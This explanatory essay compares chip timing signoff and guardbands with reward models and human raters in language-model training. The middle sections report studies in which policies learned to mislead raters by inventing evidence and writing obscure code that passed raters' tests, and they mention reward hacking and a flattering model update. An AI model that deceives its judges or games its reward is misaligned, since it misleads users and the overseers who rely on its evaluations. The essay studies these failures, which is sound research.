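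| Reduction in | Guardband cut by 40%, open-source circuits, 90 and 65 nm | Guardband cut by 30%, industrial processor, 45 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Cell area | 13% | 8% |
| Routed wirelength | 12% | 7% |
| Dynamic power (from switching) | 13% | 5% |
| Leakage power | 19% | 10% |
| Running time of the flow | 28% | 7% |

These technologies are old, so the percentages may not hold for current chips.

A smaller guardband also leaves more manufactured chips outside it. If variation is normally distributed and the original margin is three standard deviations either way, a 40% cut leaves 1.8 standard deviations, and the share of chips inside falls from 99.7% to 92.8%. But more of the smaller chips fit on a wafer, and each has fewer defects. Jeong and colleagues estimate that the number of good chips per wafer rises by up to 4% with a 27% cut, then falls once the cut passes about 40%.

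A chip manufacturer can test for slow chips and throw them away at a known cost, so the most profitable margin can be smaller than the safest one. A language-model developer can't do the same calculation without putting a price on a flawed response that reaches a user.

### Graph-based and path-based timing

Timing tools can also make the calculation itself conservative. A gate's delay depends partly on how quickly its incoming signal switches between low and high. Suppose the signal at one of a gate's two inputs switches in 20 picoseconds and the signal at the other takes 60. Graph-based analysis keeps only the worst switching time at each point, so it includes the slower signal's effect in the next gate's delay, even for paths through the faster input. Path-based analysis calculates switching times separately for each path. The difference between the two methods' delay estimates builds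 up from gate to gate.

In *Using Machine Learning to Predict Path-Based Slack from Graph-Based Timing Analysis*, Kahng, Mallappa and Saul found that graph-based and path-based slack differed by up to 110 picoseconds on a processor with 990,000 cells and a clock period of 1,200 picoseconds. Exhaustive path-based analysis took 150 times as long as graph-based analysis on that design, and 15 times as long on one with 450,000 cells. A limited mode that rechecks only selected paths can take as little as twice the time of graph-based analysis, but it may miss the worst path.

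Graph-based analysis never reports more slack than path-based analysis, so any path that passes the fast graph-based check also passes the slower path-based one. Designers can run path-based analysis only on the paths that fail, which removes false violations without letting real ones through. They usually do this late in the design, after the tools have added area and power to fix some of the false violations. Reward models have no equivalent guarantee that the score stays at or below the true quality.

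Kahng and colleagues tried to predict the path-based result from the graph-based one. Their model uses decision trees to estimate the pessimism over each pair of consecutive gates, then adds the estimates along the path. They trained it on a design after clock tree synthesis and tested it on the same design after routing. The average error fell from 9.43 to 6.06 picoseconds, and the largest from 50.78 to 39.46. In one timed test, graph-based analysis plus prediction took 351 seconds, compared with 1,080 for path-based analysis.

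The predictor loses the one-sided guarantee because it can overestimate the pessimism and hide a real violation. On one circuit, its largest optimistic error was 8.21 picoseconds, while graph-based analysis was about 4 to 7 picoseconds too pessimistic on average. Subtracting 8.21 picoseconds from every prediction to be safe would therefore help only on paths where graph-based analysis is unusually pessimistic. Kahng and colleagues attribute part of the error to paths unlike any in the training data. They intend the predictions to reduce overdesign earlier in the flow, with the signoff analysis still in place.

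### Predicting one corner from others

Signoff checks a design's timing at every corner, such as slow transistors at 0.6 volts and −40 °C. During most of the design process, a team can analyse only a few corners, so it adds a flat margin to cover the rest.

In *"Unobserved Corner" Prediction*, Kahng, Mallappa and colleagues replaced that flat margin with predicted delays. A path that is slow at one corner tends to be slow at others, so linear regression can estimate delays at unanalysed corners from those at analysed ones. To choose which corners to analyse, they started with all of them and repeatedly dropped the one that the others could best replace. On a 16-nanometre design with about a million cells, they used delays at 10 corners to predict those at the other 48, and 99% of the errors were below 0.6%, or 6 picoseconds on a 1,000-picosecond path.

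Those predictions were for other paths in the same design. In a test with 44 corners at 28 nanometres, a model trained on a different layout of the same circuit needed five analysed corners to keep 99% of errors below 1%, while a model trained on artificial circuits needed 23. The largest errors came from rare kinds of path, such as those through memories, and from corners unlike the rest. The researchers' industrial partner was willing to accept a few errors of 10% or more, because the design team has to fix minor violations at the end anyway.

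Corner analysis assumes that all the transistors on a chip vary together, but types that switch on at different voltages vary together only partly. Designers add margin for this error with derates, adjustments that speed up or slow down chosen cells in the analysis. Chandran, Sharma and Bodapati, in *A Comprehensive Approach to Characterizing VT Miscorrelation Derates*, report that a more detailed statistical analysis at Intel produced derates up to 15% smaller than those from standard methods.

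### Pessimistic scores for responses

A fixed guardband doesn't help a reward model choose between responses. A path passes if its slack is at least zero, so subtracting 21 picoseconds from every path's slack changes which paths pass. But if a fixed amount is subtracted from every response's score, the same response still scores highest. A margin can change the choice only if it is larger for responses whose scores are less certain.

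The usual way to estimate that uncertainty is to train an ensemble, a group of reward models that all score the same response. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared the plain average with two cautious scores:

lowest score = min(r₁, …, r_k)

penalised score = average of the r's − λ × variance of the r's

Suppose five reward models score two responses, and λ is 0.5.

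| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Individual scores | 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 | 1.0, 1.0, 3.0, 3.5, 4.0 |
| Average | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Penalised score | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Lowest score | 1.9 | 1.0 |

The average favours B because three of the models like it very much. Both cautious scores favour A.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula:

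cautious score = −β × ln( average of exp(−r / β) )

where β is the strength of the KL penalty. Response B scores 2.42 when β = 10, 1.79 when β = 1 and 1.09 when β = 0.1, while A stays close to 2.0. With a large β the formula approaches the average, and with a small β it approaches the lowest score. In between, it is roughly the average minus the variance divided by 2β, so a λ of 0.5 corresponds to a β of 1. A developer who weakens the KL penalty should therefore also score more cautiously. The formula takes the spread of scores as a correct description of the uncertainty, which is a strong assumption for an ensemble.

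The reward models' scores also need a common baseline, which Bradley-Terry training alone doesn't ensure. If one model's scores for a prompt are all 5 points lower than the others', taking the lowest score just means using that model's score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent this by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the scores of the two responses in each pair towards a sum of zero.

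### What ensembles achieved in 2023

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on identical data, changing only the random seed, and used a larger reward model as the gold standard. The models in their main ensemble had 44 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% over a single reward model. The improvement was about 75% when the researchers reversed 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement among raters. The two cautious scores showed no overoptimisation, but the average score did when the labels were noisy.

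Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The cautious scores reduced overoptimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. With noisy labels, the variance among the five models grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their average, but only about 20% when it trained on the penalised score. Policies trained on the average apparently found responses that some of the models scored too highly.

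Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results with preference data from people. They pretrained a language model five times from scratch with different seeds, then made five reward models from each version. All 25 had similar accuracy on ordinary test pairs. But when two of the largest reward models came from different pretraining runs, they ranked different summaries first out of 16 about 60% of the time, compared with 43% when they came from the same run. The table shows how often a larger reward model scored the best of 64 summaries above one from the starting policy.

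| Reward model | Average | Average minus one standard deviation | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | | |
| Five models, same pretraining run | 87.3% | 87.2% | 86.8% |
| Five models, different pretraining runs | 90.0% | 89.5% | 88.3% |

Most of the benefit came from using different pretraining runs, which are expensive. The cautious scores did slightly worse than the plain average. They did slightly better only with smaller reward models, whose scores probably vary more from seed to seed.

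Even the more varied ensembles shared some errors. Policies trained to be helpful wrote roughly 50% of their answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries instead became short and left out numbers. All five reward models scored these changes as improvements, so disagreement among them did not reveal the errors.

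Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models in an ensemble disagree near the boundary between good and bad responses in their training data, but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from it. Optimisation pushes a policy into those distant regions. Reward models do disagree more as training goes on, so rising variance in their scores is a useful warning sign, but low variance is weak evidence that a response is good.

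### Shared errors

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that as a developer averages more reward models from similar training runs, the optimal policy's true reward approaches what it would be if the reward were the average of infinitely many such models. This is as good as training on the true reward if the models' errors cancel out, but the policy will learn any bias the models share, however many the developer averages.

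Suppose each reward model's error has a standard deviation of 1, and 80% of its variance comes from mistakes that all of them make. Averaging five models reduces the variance to

0.8 + 0.2 / 5 = 0.84

so the error of the average has a standard deviation of 0.92. The models differ from one another only by the remaining 20%, a standard deviation of about 0.45. A developer who took that spread for the whole error and subtracted twice as much, 0.89, would expect about 2% of responses to remain overrated. With normal errors, the true figure would be about 16%.

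The damage from the remaining error depends on the KL penalty. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that an error's effect on the best policy grows exponentially with the error's size divided by the penalty strength. A margin that seemed adequate in one training run can therefore fail in another that uses the same reward model with a weaker penalty.

Several researchers have sought other measures of uncertainty, partly because scoring every response with several large models takes a lot of memory and computing. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes an uncertainty estimate that developers can add to a single reward model after training. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) bases its best-of-n penalty on a separate function meant to give low values to the policy's typical responses and high values to unusual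 ones. The researchers trained this function only on school mathematics problems, then tested it on harder mathematics and other kinds of reasoning. Such a penalty could catch an error that every member of an ensemble shares if the response looks unusual, but it also penalises good responses that are unusual.

Caution at one training stage doesn't ensure safety at the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that keeping a policy closer to its reference during training on a fixed dataset can make reward hacking worse when the policy later trains on its own responses. This happens when those responses fall outside the reward model's training data.

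### When old errors predict new ones

Any margin set from past errors, including one set by the k/(n + 1) rule, relies on new cases resembling the old ones. Optimisation breaks this assumption by selecting candidates partly for their errors. Suppose a reward model's score equals true quality plus independent noise, both normal with a standard deviation of 1. A margin of 1.645 covers 95% of the errors on randomly chosen responses. But if the developer picks the highest-scoring of 100 responses, the same reward model's error on that response exceeds 1.645 about 56% of the time.

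Chip optimisers cause the same problem on a smaller scale. A tool stops working on a path once the fast timer passes it, so the paths it leaves alone are disproportionately those with optimistic timing estimates. Designers can still use guardbands because both timers model the same physics, which tends to limit how much their results differ, and because signoff checks the design afterwards. A reward model's error has no comparable limit, and human judges check only a sample of responses.

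Engineers require a chip design to pass at its worst corner, which is a physical condition they chose because the chip may have to work in it. Taking the lowest score in an ensemble of reward models is a similar check, but that score doesn't bound the true quality, because the models are only samples from similar training runs. A sixth model trained the same way as the first five would give a new lowest score about one time in six. The true quality could be lower still if all six share an error.

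The ordinary guardband is more promising for accepting or rejecting a whole policy, because the developer can set a pass mark for that decision. For each past policy, the developer would record how far the win rate predicted by the reward model exceeded the one that people gave, then use those errors to set the margin for the next policy. By the k/(n + 1) rule, even a margin equal to the largest past error gives 95% coverage only if there are at least 19 past policies. The next policy also has to come from a similar training process, because a longer run or a weaker KL penalty would make the old errors a poor guide.

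Developers could also define conditions in advance, as chip designers define corners. A new policy might have to do at least as well as the old one on medical questions, in long conversations and in each supported language, with people judging a separate sample for each. This would catch a policy that improves on average but gets worse in one of those areas. The list could never be as complete as a chip's corners, though. A chip's specification gives the highest and lowest voltage and temperature the chip must tolerate, and nobody can write such limits for users' requests.

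## Whether human judgment can serve as signoff

A safety margin makes sense only if a more reliable check comes after it. For a chip that check is signoff, and for a language model it is usually human judgment. Both produce errors, but engineers know a good deal about signoff's errors because they can compare its results with more detailed simulations and finished chips. Developers of language models know much less about their raters' errors, and training can make those errors more common.

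### How engineers check a signoff timer

A signoff timer is the last in a chain of models. The foundry, the company that manufactures the chip, measures test transistors and fits equations to their behaviour. A circuit simulator such as HSPICE uses those equations to calculate how the voltages in a single cell change over time, and so how long the cell takes to respond. Library developers repeat the calculation for many combinations of input switching time and electrical load, and store the delays in a table. The timer interpolates between the entries. If the delay is 20 picoseconds for one load and 30 for twice that load, the timer calculates 25 for a load halfway between, where the simulator might give 24.

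Engineers can't simulate a whole large chip in this much detail, so they compare the timer with the simulator on selected cells and paths. Foundries also certify particular tools for particular manufacturing processes. Design And Reuse's *Siemens’ IC design solutions now certified for Intel 14A and Intel 18A-P* announces one such certification.

Certification matters commercially as well as technically. According to Hu and Kahng, both product owners and the business arrangements between chip designers and foundries require "golden" tools at the handoff to manufacturing. They list the usual objections to using a learned model for signoff: it makes errors, engineers may not be able to explain or diagnose them, and it may not work on a new design. IEEE CEDA's *Machine Learning Assisted Sign-Off*, a summary of a talk, adds that signoff rests on established mathematics and physical law, and sometimes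 needs an exact solution. Most of these objections would also apply to human raters.

Certified tools still give different results. Han and colleagues compared the 2013 releases of two foundry-qualified timers and found paths on which their slacks differed by about 110 picoseconds, a third of the clock period at 3 GHz. The gap could be larger for the parts of a path than for the whole, because one timer could be optimistic for cells and pessimistic for wires. In the examples they plotted, the timers differed by 150 picoseconds on a cell's delay and 170 on a wire's, but only 100 on the two together. Two timers can therefore give similar slack for a path but different delays for its cells and wires. With extreme loads and switching times, cell delays could differ by more than 300 picoseconds.

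Those releases are 13 years old, and current ones may agree more or less closely. Tool licences forbid benchmarking, which is probably one reason published comparisons are rare.

When two timers disagree, engineers can check both against a more detailed calculation. Han and colleagues did this with HSPICE and found that one timer matched it to within 0.02 picoseconds, while the other was further off. Both timers had passed qualification, so passing did not mean they were equally accurate. Two people who disagree about which of two answers is kinder have no comparable calculation to consult.

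### What finished chips reveal

HSPICE is also a model, and the finished chip can behave differently from its predictions. A test engineer can raise the clock speed until the chip fails, identify the path responsible and compare it with the path the timer ranked slowest. Slides from NTU (2025), a university in Taiwan, cite earlier work in which drops in the supply voltage caused mismatches between the two.

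Small voltage errors can change circuit delays substantially. An engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Designers Face Growing Problems With On-Chip Power Distribution* had seen delays vary by up to 25% when a 0.5-volt supply moved by 10 millivolts, or 2%. That could turn a 40-picosecond delay into a 50-picosecond one. A timing tool can apply its delay tables correctly and still compute the wrong delay if the power analysis gave it the wrong voltage.

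Some timing failures fall outside the usual calculation. *Electrical Failure Analysis of Speckled Shmoo and Shmoo Stripping failures* describes how engineers diagnose timing failures from a shmoo plot, a grid showing the voltages and clock speeds at which a chip passes its tests. The causes include late signals and uneven clock arrival, which timing analysis covers, and signals that cross between parts of the chip with unrelated clocks. Engineers need a separate check for these crossing signals because they have no fixed deadline, so ordinary slack isn't meaningful for them.

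When a chip fails badly enough, the company must correct the design and manufacture it again, which engineers call a respin. SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer* says that a single set of advanced masks, the patterns used in manufacture, costs tens of millions of dollars, and that a respin also adds months to the schedule.

Respins have become normal. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) found that only 5% of respondents working on custom chips reported first-silicon success, meaning the first manufacturing run was good enough for production. The figure was 14.4% in 2024. Siemens' *The 2022 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study* (2022) reported 24% for 2022, down from about 30% over the previous two decades.

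The exact size of the fall is uncertain. Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), an overview of the same survey, gives 320 participants on custom-chip projects, so 5% is about 16 people. Many work on processors and AI accelerators, which are unusually complex. The survey's recruitment method also changed in 2024, which weakens comparisons with earlier years. Siemens sells software meant to prevent respins, although it says the survey doesn't establish a cause. Some respins are also planned. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* quotes a Synopsys executive who says some large chipmakers allow for as many as four.

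The 5% is not a measure of how accurate timing signoff is, because many respins have nothing to do with timing. A functional error means that the chip does the wrong thing even when every signal arrives on time. A layout can match its netlist exactly and pass every timing check while containing such an error. SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* gives the leading causes of respins in the 2022 survey, in order:

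1. logic or functional errors
2. analog circuits
3. power consumption
4. clocking
5. manufacturing yield

The top causes of respins have been fairly stable, but the mix below them changes. Siemens reported from the 2018 survey that functional and clocking errors had become less common since 2012, and attributed the fall in first-silicon success to other problems, including paths that were too slow or too fast and drops in supply voltage. For 2024, Clarke's *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* reports that functional errors still led but were stable or falling, while errors in yield, reliability, safety and security were rising. In 2026, functional errors remained a major cause, alongside firmware, power, clocking and timing. The public summary doesn't give a percentage for each cause, and one respin can have several causes, so we can't calculate how often a path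 passes timing signoff and then fails in silicon.

Functional errors also show that some parts of chip design have no clear pass mark. Mentor Graphics' *2020 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study* (2020) asked teams how they decided that functional testing was finished. The possible answers included passing every planned test, running out of ideas for tests, and reaching the date in the project plan "regardless of status". People who evaluate language models also stop for reasons like these.

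### How far raters agree, and on what

Agreement between human raters varies with the task and with how carefully the developer manages them. In the summarisation studies, Stiennon and colleagues agreed with their closely managed raters 77% of the time when comparing pairs, while Ziegler and colleagues agreed with theirs 46% of the time when choosing the best of four. These figures aren't directly comparable, because guessing would give 50% on pairs and 25% on the best of four.

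More recently, Liu and colleagues tested what raters need to produce useful labels. The same people labelled three similar sets of preference pairs under different conditions, and the team trained a reward model on each set. The starting reward model averaged 71.0 on a group of benchmarks.

| What the raters had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
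| Also notes on the type of task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also a written protocol, search engines and language-model assistants | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Before relabelling, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 may be noise. The gain of 3.2 is much harder to dismiss. Under the full protocol, raters had to check facts with a search engine, and they had a language model run any code whose correctness was in question. Raters added little when they only read two responses and picked one, but they became useful when they checked the facts and code.

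The experiment measures the resulting reward models, so it doesn't establish how often the raters agreed with one another or with an expert. A rater who relies on a language model for assistance may also accept a false claim if that model makes the same mistakes as the policy. The protocol forbids raters from leaving the decision to a model, but a rater who can't follow a technical argument may have little other basis for deciding.

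Style is another source of error. Liu and colleagues report results on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model still picks the better answer when the style of the two answers changes. In the hard version, the worse answer has the more elaborate style, and four of nine earlier open reward models picked the better answer less than half the time. The accuracy of another fell from 92.1% in the easy version to 54.0% in the hard one. Liu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model fell only from 97.0% to 86.5%, so better data can remove much of this weakness.

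We can't infer raters' biases directly from these scores, because language models also produced much of the training data. But people have similar weaknesses. Earlier studies cited in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that raters approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. The best-known case since is the flattering GPT-4o update of 2025, which users preferred in tests.

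### Policies that mislead their raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues also measured how raters' accuracy changes when a policy trains on an imitation of their judgment. They chose tasks with known answers so they could check the raters as well as the policy. The models had 7 billion parameters and are now well out of date, but few experiments separate the raters' accuracy from the policy's so clearly.

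In the reading task, the model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, and a question with two possible answers. It chose one and argued for it. A panel of three to five people with no time limit had already settled the right answer. The experiment's 35 raters, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide. Reading the passage at an ordinary pace would take about 15 minutes, so they could only skim it.

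In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on inputs of their own. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, of which there were 34 on average. Raters in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether the model had produced an output before or after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters approved |
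|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier human verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, passing the two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The share of correct outputs barely changed in any of the three. In the first row, raters ended up wrong more than half the time.

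Nobody had asked the models to deceive anyone. In the reading task, they learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to make consistent arguments for false conclusions. In the programming task, they learned to write code that was harder to read, contained fewer of the common mistakes people look for, and passed all the tests raters thought to write. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that was almost perfect at recognising a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on these models.

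In the programming figures, two raters' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with each other, but only 0.49 with the truth. If the raters' errors had been independent, their verdicts would have had a correlation of about 0.49², or 0.24, with each other. Most of their agreement therefore came from making the same mistakes, so agreement between raters can be a misleading sign of accuracy.

Hiring more raters doesn't help much in that situation. With equally good raters, the average of k verdicts has a correlation with the truth of

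0.49 × √( k / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.63) )

For five raters this is 0.58, and it cannot exceed 0.62 no matter how many raters the developer hires. If the raters' errors were independent, five raters would reach 0.78. High agreement between raters shows that the measurement is repeatable, but not that it is correct.

The experiment has limits. Wen and colleagues never varied the time allowed, so we can't tell how much of the error came from haste. They based the reward on just two easy tests because raters wrote only 2.4 on average. The reward therefore matched the raters' own checking well but measured correctness poorly, and a developer with all 34 tests would base the reward on all of them. Stronger models also make fewer mistakes on tasks like these, though the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

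### Measuring the raters

Chip engineers check a timer on cells whose delay they can simulate. A language-model developer can do something similar by mixing questions with known answers into the raters' work. The approval rate has two parts:

approval = share correct × approval of correct answers + share wrong × approval of wrong answers

Suppose a policy is right 60% of the time, and raters approve 75% of its correct answers and 41% of its wrong ones. Overall approval is 0.45 + 0.164, or about 61%. If training leaves the policy no more accurate but raises approval of wrong answers to 65%, overall approval rises to 0.45 + 0.26, or 71%, and the policy appears to have improved by about ten points.

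A developer who has measured both approval rates on the known questions can undo this:

share correct = (approval − approval of wrong answers) / (approval of correct answers − approval of wrong answers)

Before training, this gives (0.614 − 0.41) / 0.34 = 0.6, and afterwards (0.71 − 0.65) / 0.10 = 0.6. But the correction also multiplies any error in the measured approval rate, and the multiplier grows as raters get worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. An error of two points shifts the estimate by about six points before training and by 20 points afterwards, so the correction can't make up for the raters' lost ability.

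The developer has to repeat the measurement for each new policy, as with the audit pairs for a reward model. The questions with known answers must also resemble the real ones, which is difficult when the real ones are hard because nobody knows the answer.

### The comparison point by point

| | Timing signoff | Human judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The same tool, settings and layout should give the same slack | Raters disagree, and agreement can come from shared errors |
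| Written pass mark | Slack of at least zero at every corner | Usually only a choice between two responses |
| Direction of error | Often deliberately pessimistic | Often too generous to long, confident or flattering answers |
| Independence from the proxy | Partial: both timers can use the same delay tables | Partial: the reward model learned from similar raters |
| Later outcome | Measurements of the finished chip | Sometimes a complaint or a failure, often nothing |

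The missing pass mark is the problem developers can do the most to fix. For example, they can require a medical answer to contain no false statements and to tell the user when to see a doctor, and have a rater check each requirement separately. The written protocol in Liu and colleagues is a step in this direction, but it is still meant for choosing the better of two responses.

The direction of error is a more serious difference. Graph-based timing is pessimistic compared with path-based timing, so its mistakes mostly cause unnecessary work. Raters' best-documented mistake is the opposite one, approving answers they should reject. A strict instruction such as "reject anything you can't verify" would reverse the direction, but raters would then reject many good answers, and developers would have to measure how many.

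Neither signoff timing nor human judgment is fully independent of the proxy it checks. If a cell's delay table is wrong, the fast timer and the signoff timer can both pass a path that is too slow. A chip team eventually discovers the error by testing the manufactured chip. Language model developers have no comparable test, so independence matters more for them. They can get some of it by choosing final judges who did not supply the training data and who have more time, different expertise and access to sources.

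### Why the analogy holds, and where it breaks

Signoff can be useful even when it is sometimes wrong. Qualified timers have differed by a third of a fast clock cycle, and nearly every project in the latest survey needed more than one manufacturing run, yet nobody proposes sending chips to the factory based on HPWL. Signoff is useful because it is more accurate than the earlier estimates and because a team can't declare a design finished while the check is failing. A panel of careful raters could serve the same purpose for reward models. It would be expensive and sometimes wrong, but it would still catch failures that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite expert testers' doubts, which was a failure of the decision rule rather than of the testers.

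The case for using human judgment as signoff is strongest for matters of taste. Readers' opinions are close to the ground truth about whether they enjoy a story, and a reward model can only approximate those opinions. But a reader's opinion about whether a program works or a historical claim is true is itself a proxy, and sometimes a poor one.

A policy can change how well its judge performs. Chip teams optimise against signoff to some extent, since they repair the paths it reports as late and leave alone any that it wrongly passes, but a layout cannot change how the timer works. A response is addressed to the person judging it, and in the reading experiment the responses made the raters worse at judging. A correlation measured on the old policy's answers would not have revealed this.

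Human signoff also usually lacks a later check like the testing of a manufactured chip. A chip with a slow path fails on a test bench, and with tens of millions of dollars at stake, the people testing it have a strong reason to find out why. A person who gets a plausible but false answer may never learn that it was false, and if they do, they may not tell the developer. The withdrawal of the GPT-4o update shows that release can expose a mistake quickly when the fault is obvious and affects almost everyone, but a subtle error in one answer out of 200 on tax law could go unnoticed for years.

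For these reasons, ordinary ratings shouldn't serve as signoff on questions of fact. Judgments from raters who have enough time, tools and a written standard come closer to signoff, as long as someone keeps checking those judgments on current outputs.

### Tests, proofs and measured outcomes

The two fields are most alike where an answer can be checked without relying on opinion. Liu and colleagues describe how developers now train models with rewards based on comparing a mathematical answer to a known solution or running a program through tests. In one case, the two fields share a final check. The language-model agents in *Retrieve, Schedule, Reflect* tune chip designs, so a timing tool can measure the slack in their designs, which persuasive writing can't affect.

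Checking a program with tests avoids the risk that a persuasive answer will mislead a reviewer, but tests can miss errors. A program that fails on 2% of inputs will pass 34 randomly chosen tests about half the time, since 0.98³⁴ is 0.50. Catching it with 95% probability would take about 149 tests. Training makes the problem worse if the same tests supply the reward and the final check, because the policy can learn to produce whatever passes them. Keeping some tests out of training helps, and so does writing tests for unusual inputs. Ashish Darbari, who runs the verification company Axiomise, told Semiconductor Engineering that within two or three weeks his teams regularly find errors in fault handling that the designers had run out of time to look for.

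A formal proof covers every case. A proof checker, a program that verifies each logical step, will reject an invalid argument however convincing it sounds. But it can't establish that the proved statement is the one anybody wanted. For example, a sorting program that always returns an empty list can be proved to always return its output in order. To rule this out, the specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

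Chip teams have met this problem at a much larger scale. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes products that fail even though each block is correct, the formal properties pass and the software starts up in emulation. The failures come from interactions between parts that different teams checked separately, often under unwritten assumptions. Similarly, a language-model agent could edit a large program so that every function passes its own tests but the system loses data when two of them run at once.

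Measured outcomes can catch such failures, because they involve the whole system. A developer can record whether a repaired program stopped crashing, whether a forecast came true or whether an experiment worked. These results arrive late, and factors other than the agent's work also affect them. They can also mislead if the developer measures the wrong thing. For example, if the measure is whether a customer's complaint was closed, an agent can succeed by making complaints tiresome to pursue.

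All of these checks miss some qualities, such as readability. After training, the programs in Wen and colleagues' study were harder to read, which a test suite cannot detect. Using all 34 tests as the reward would probably have made more of the programs correct, but it would not have favoured code that another programmer could safely change.
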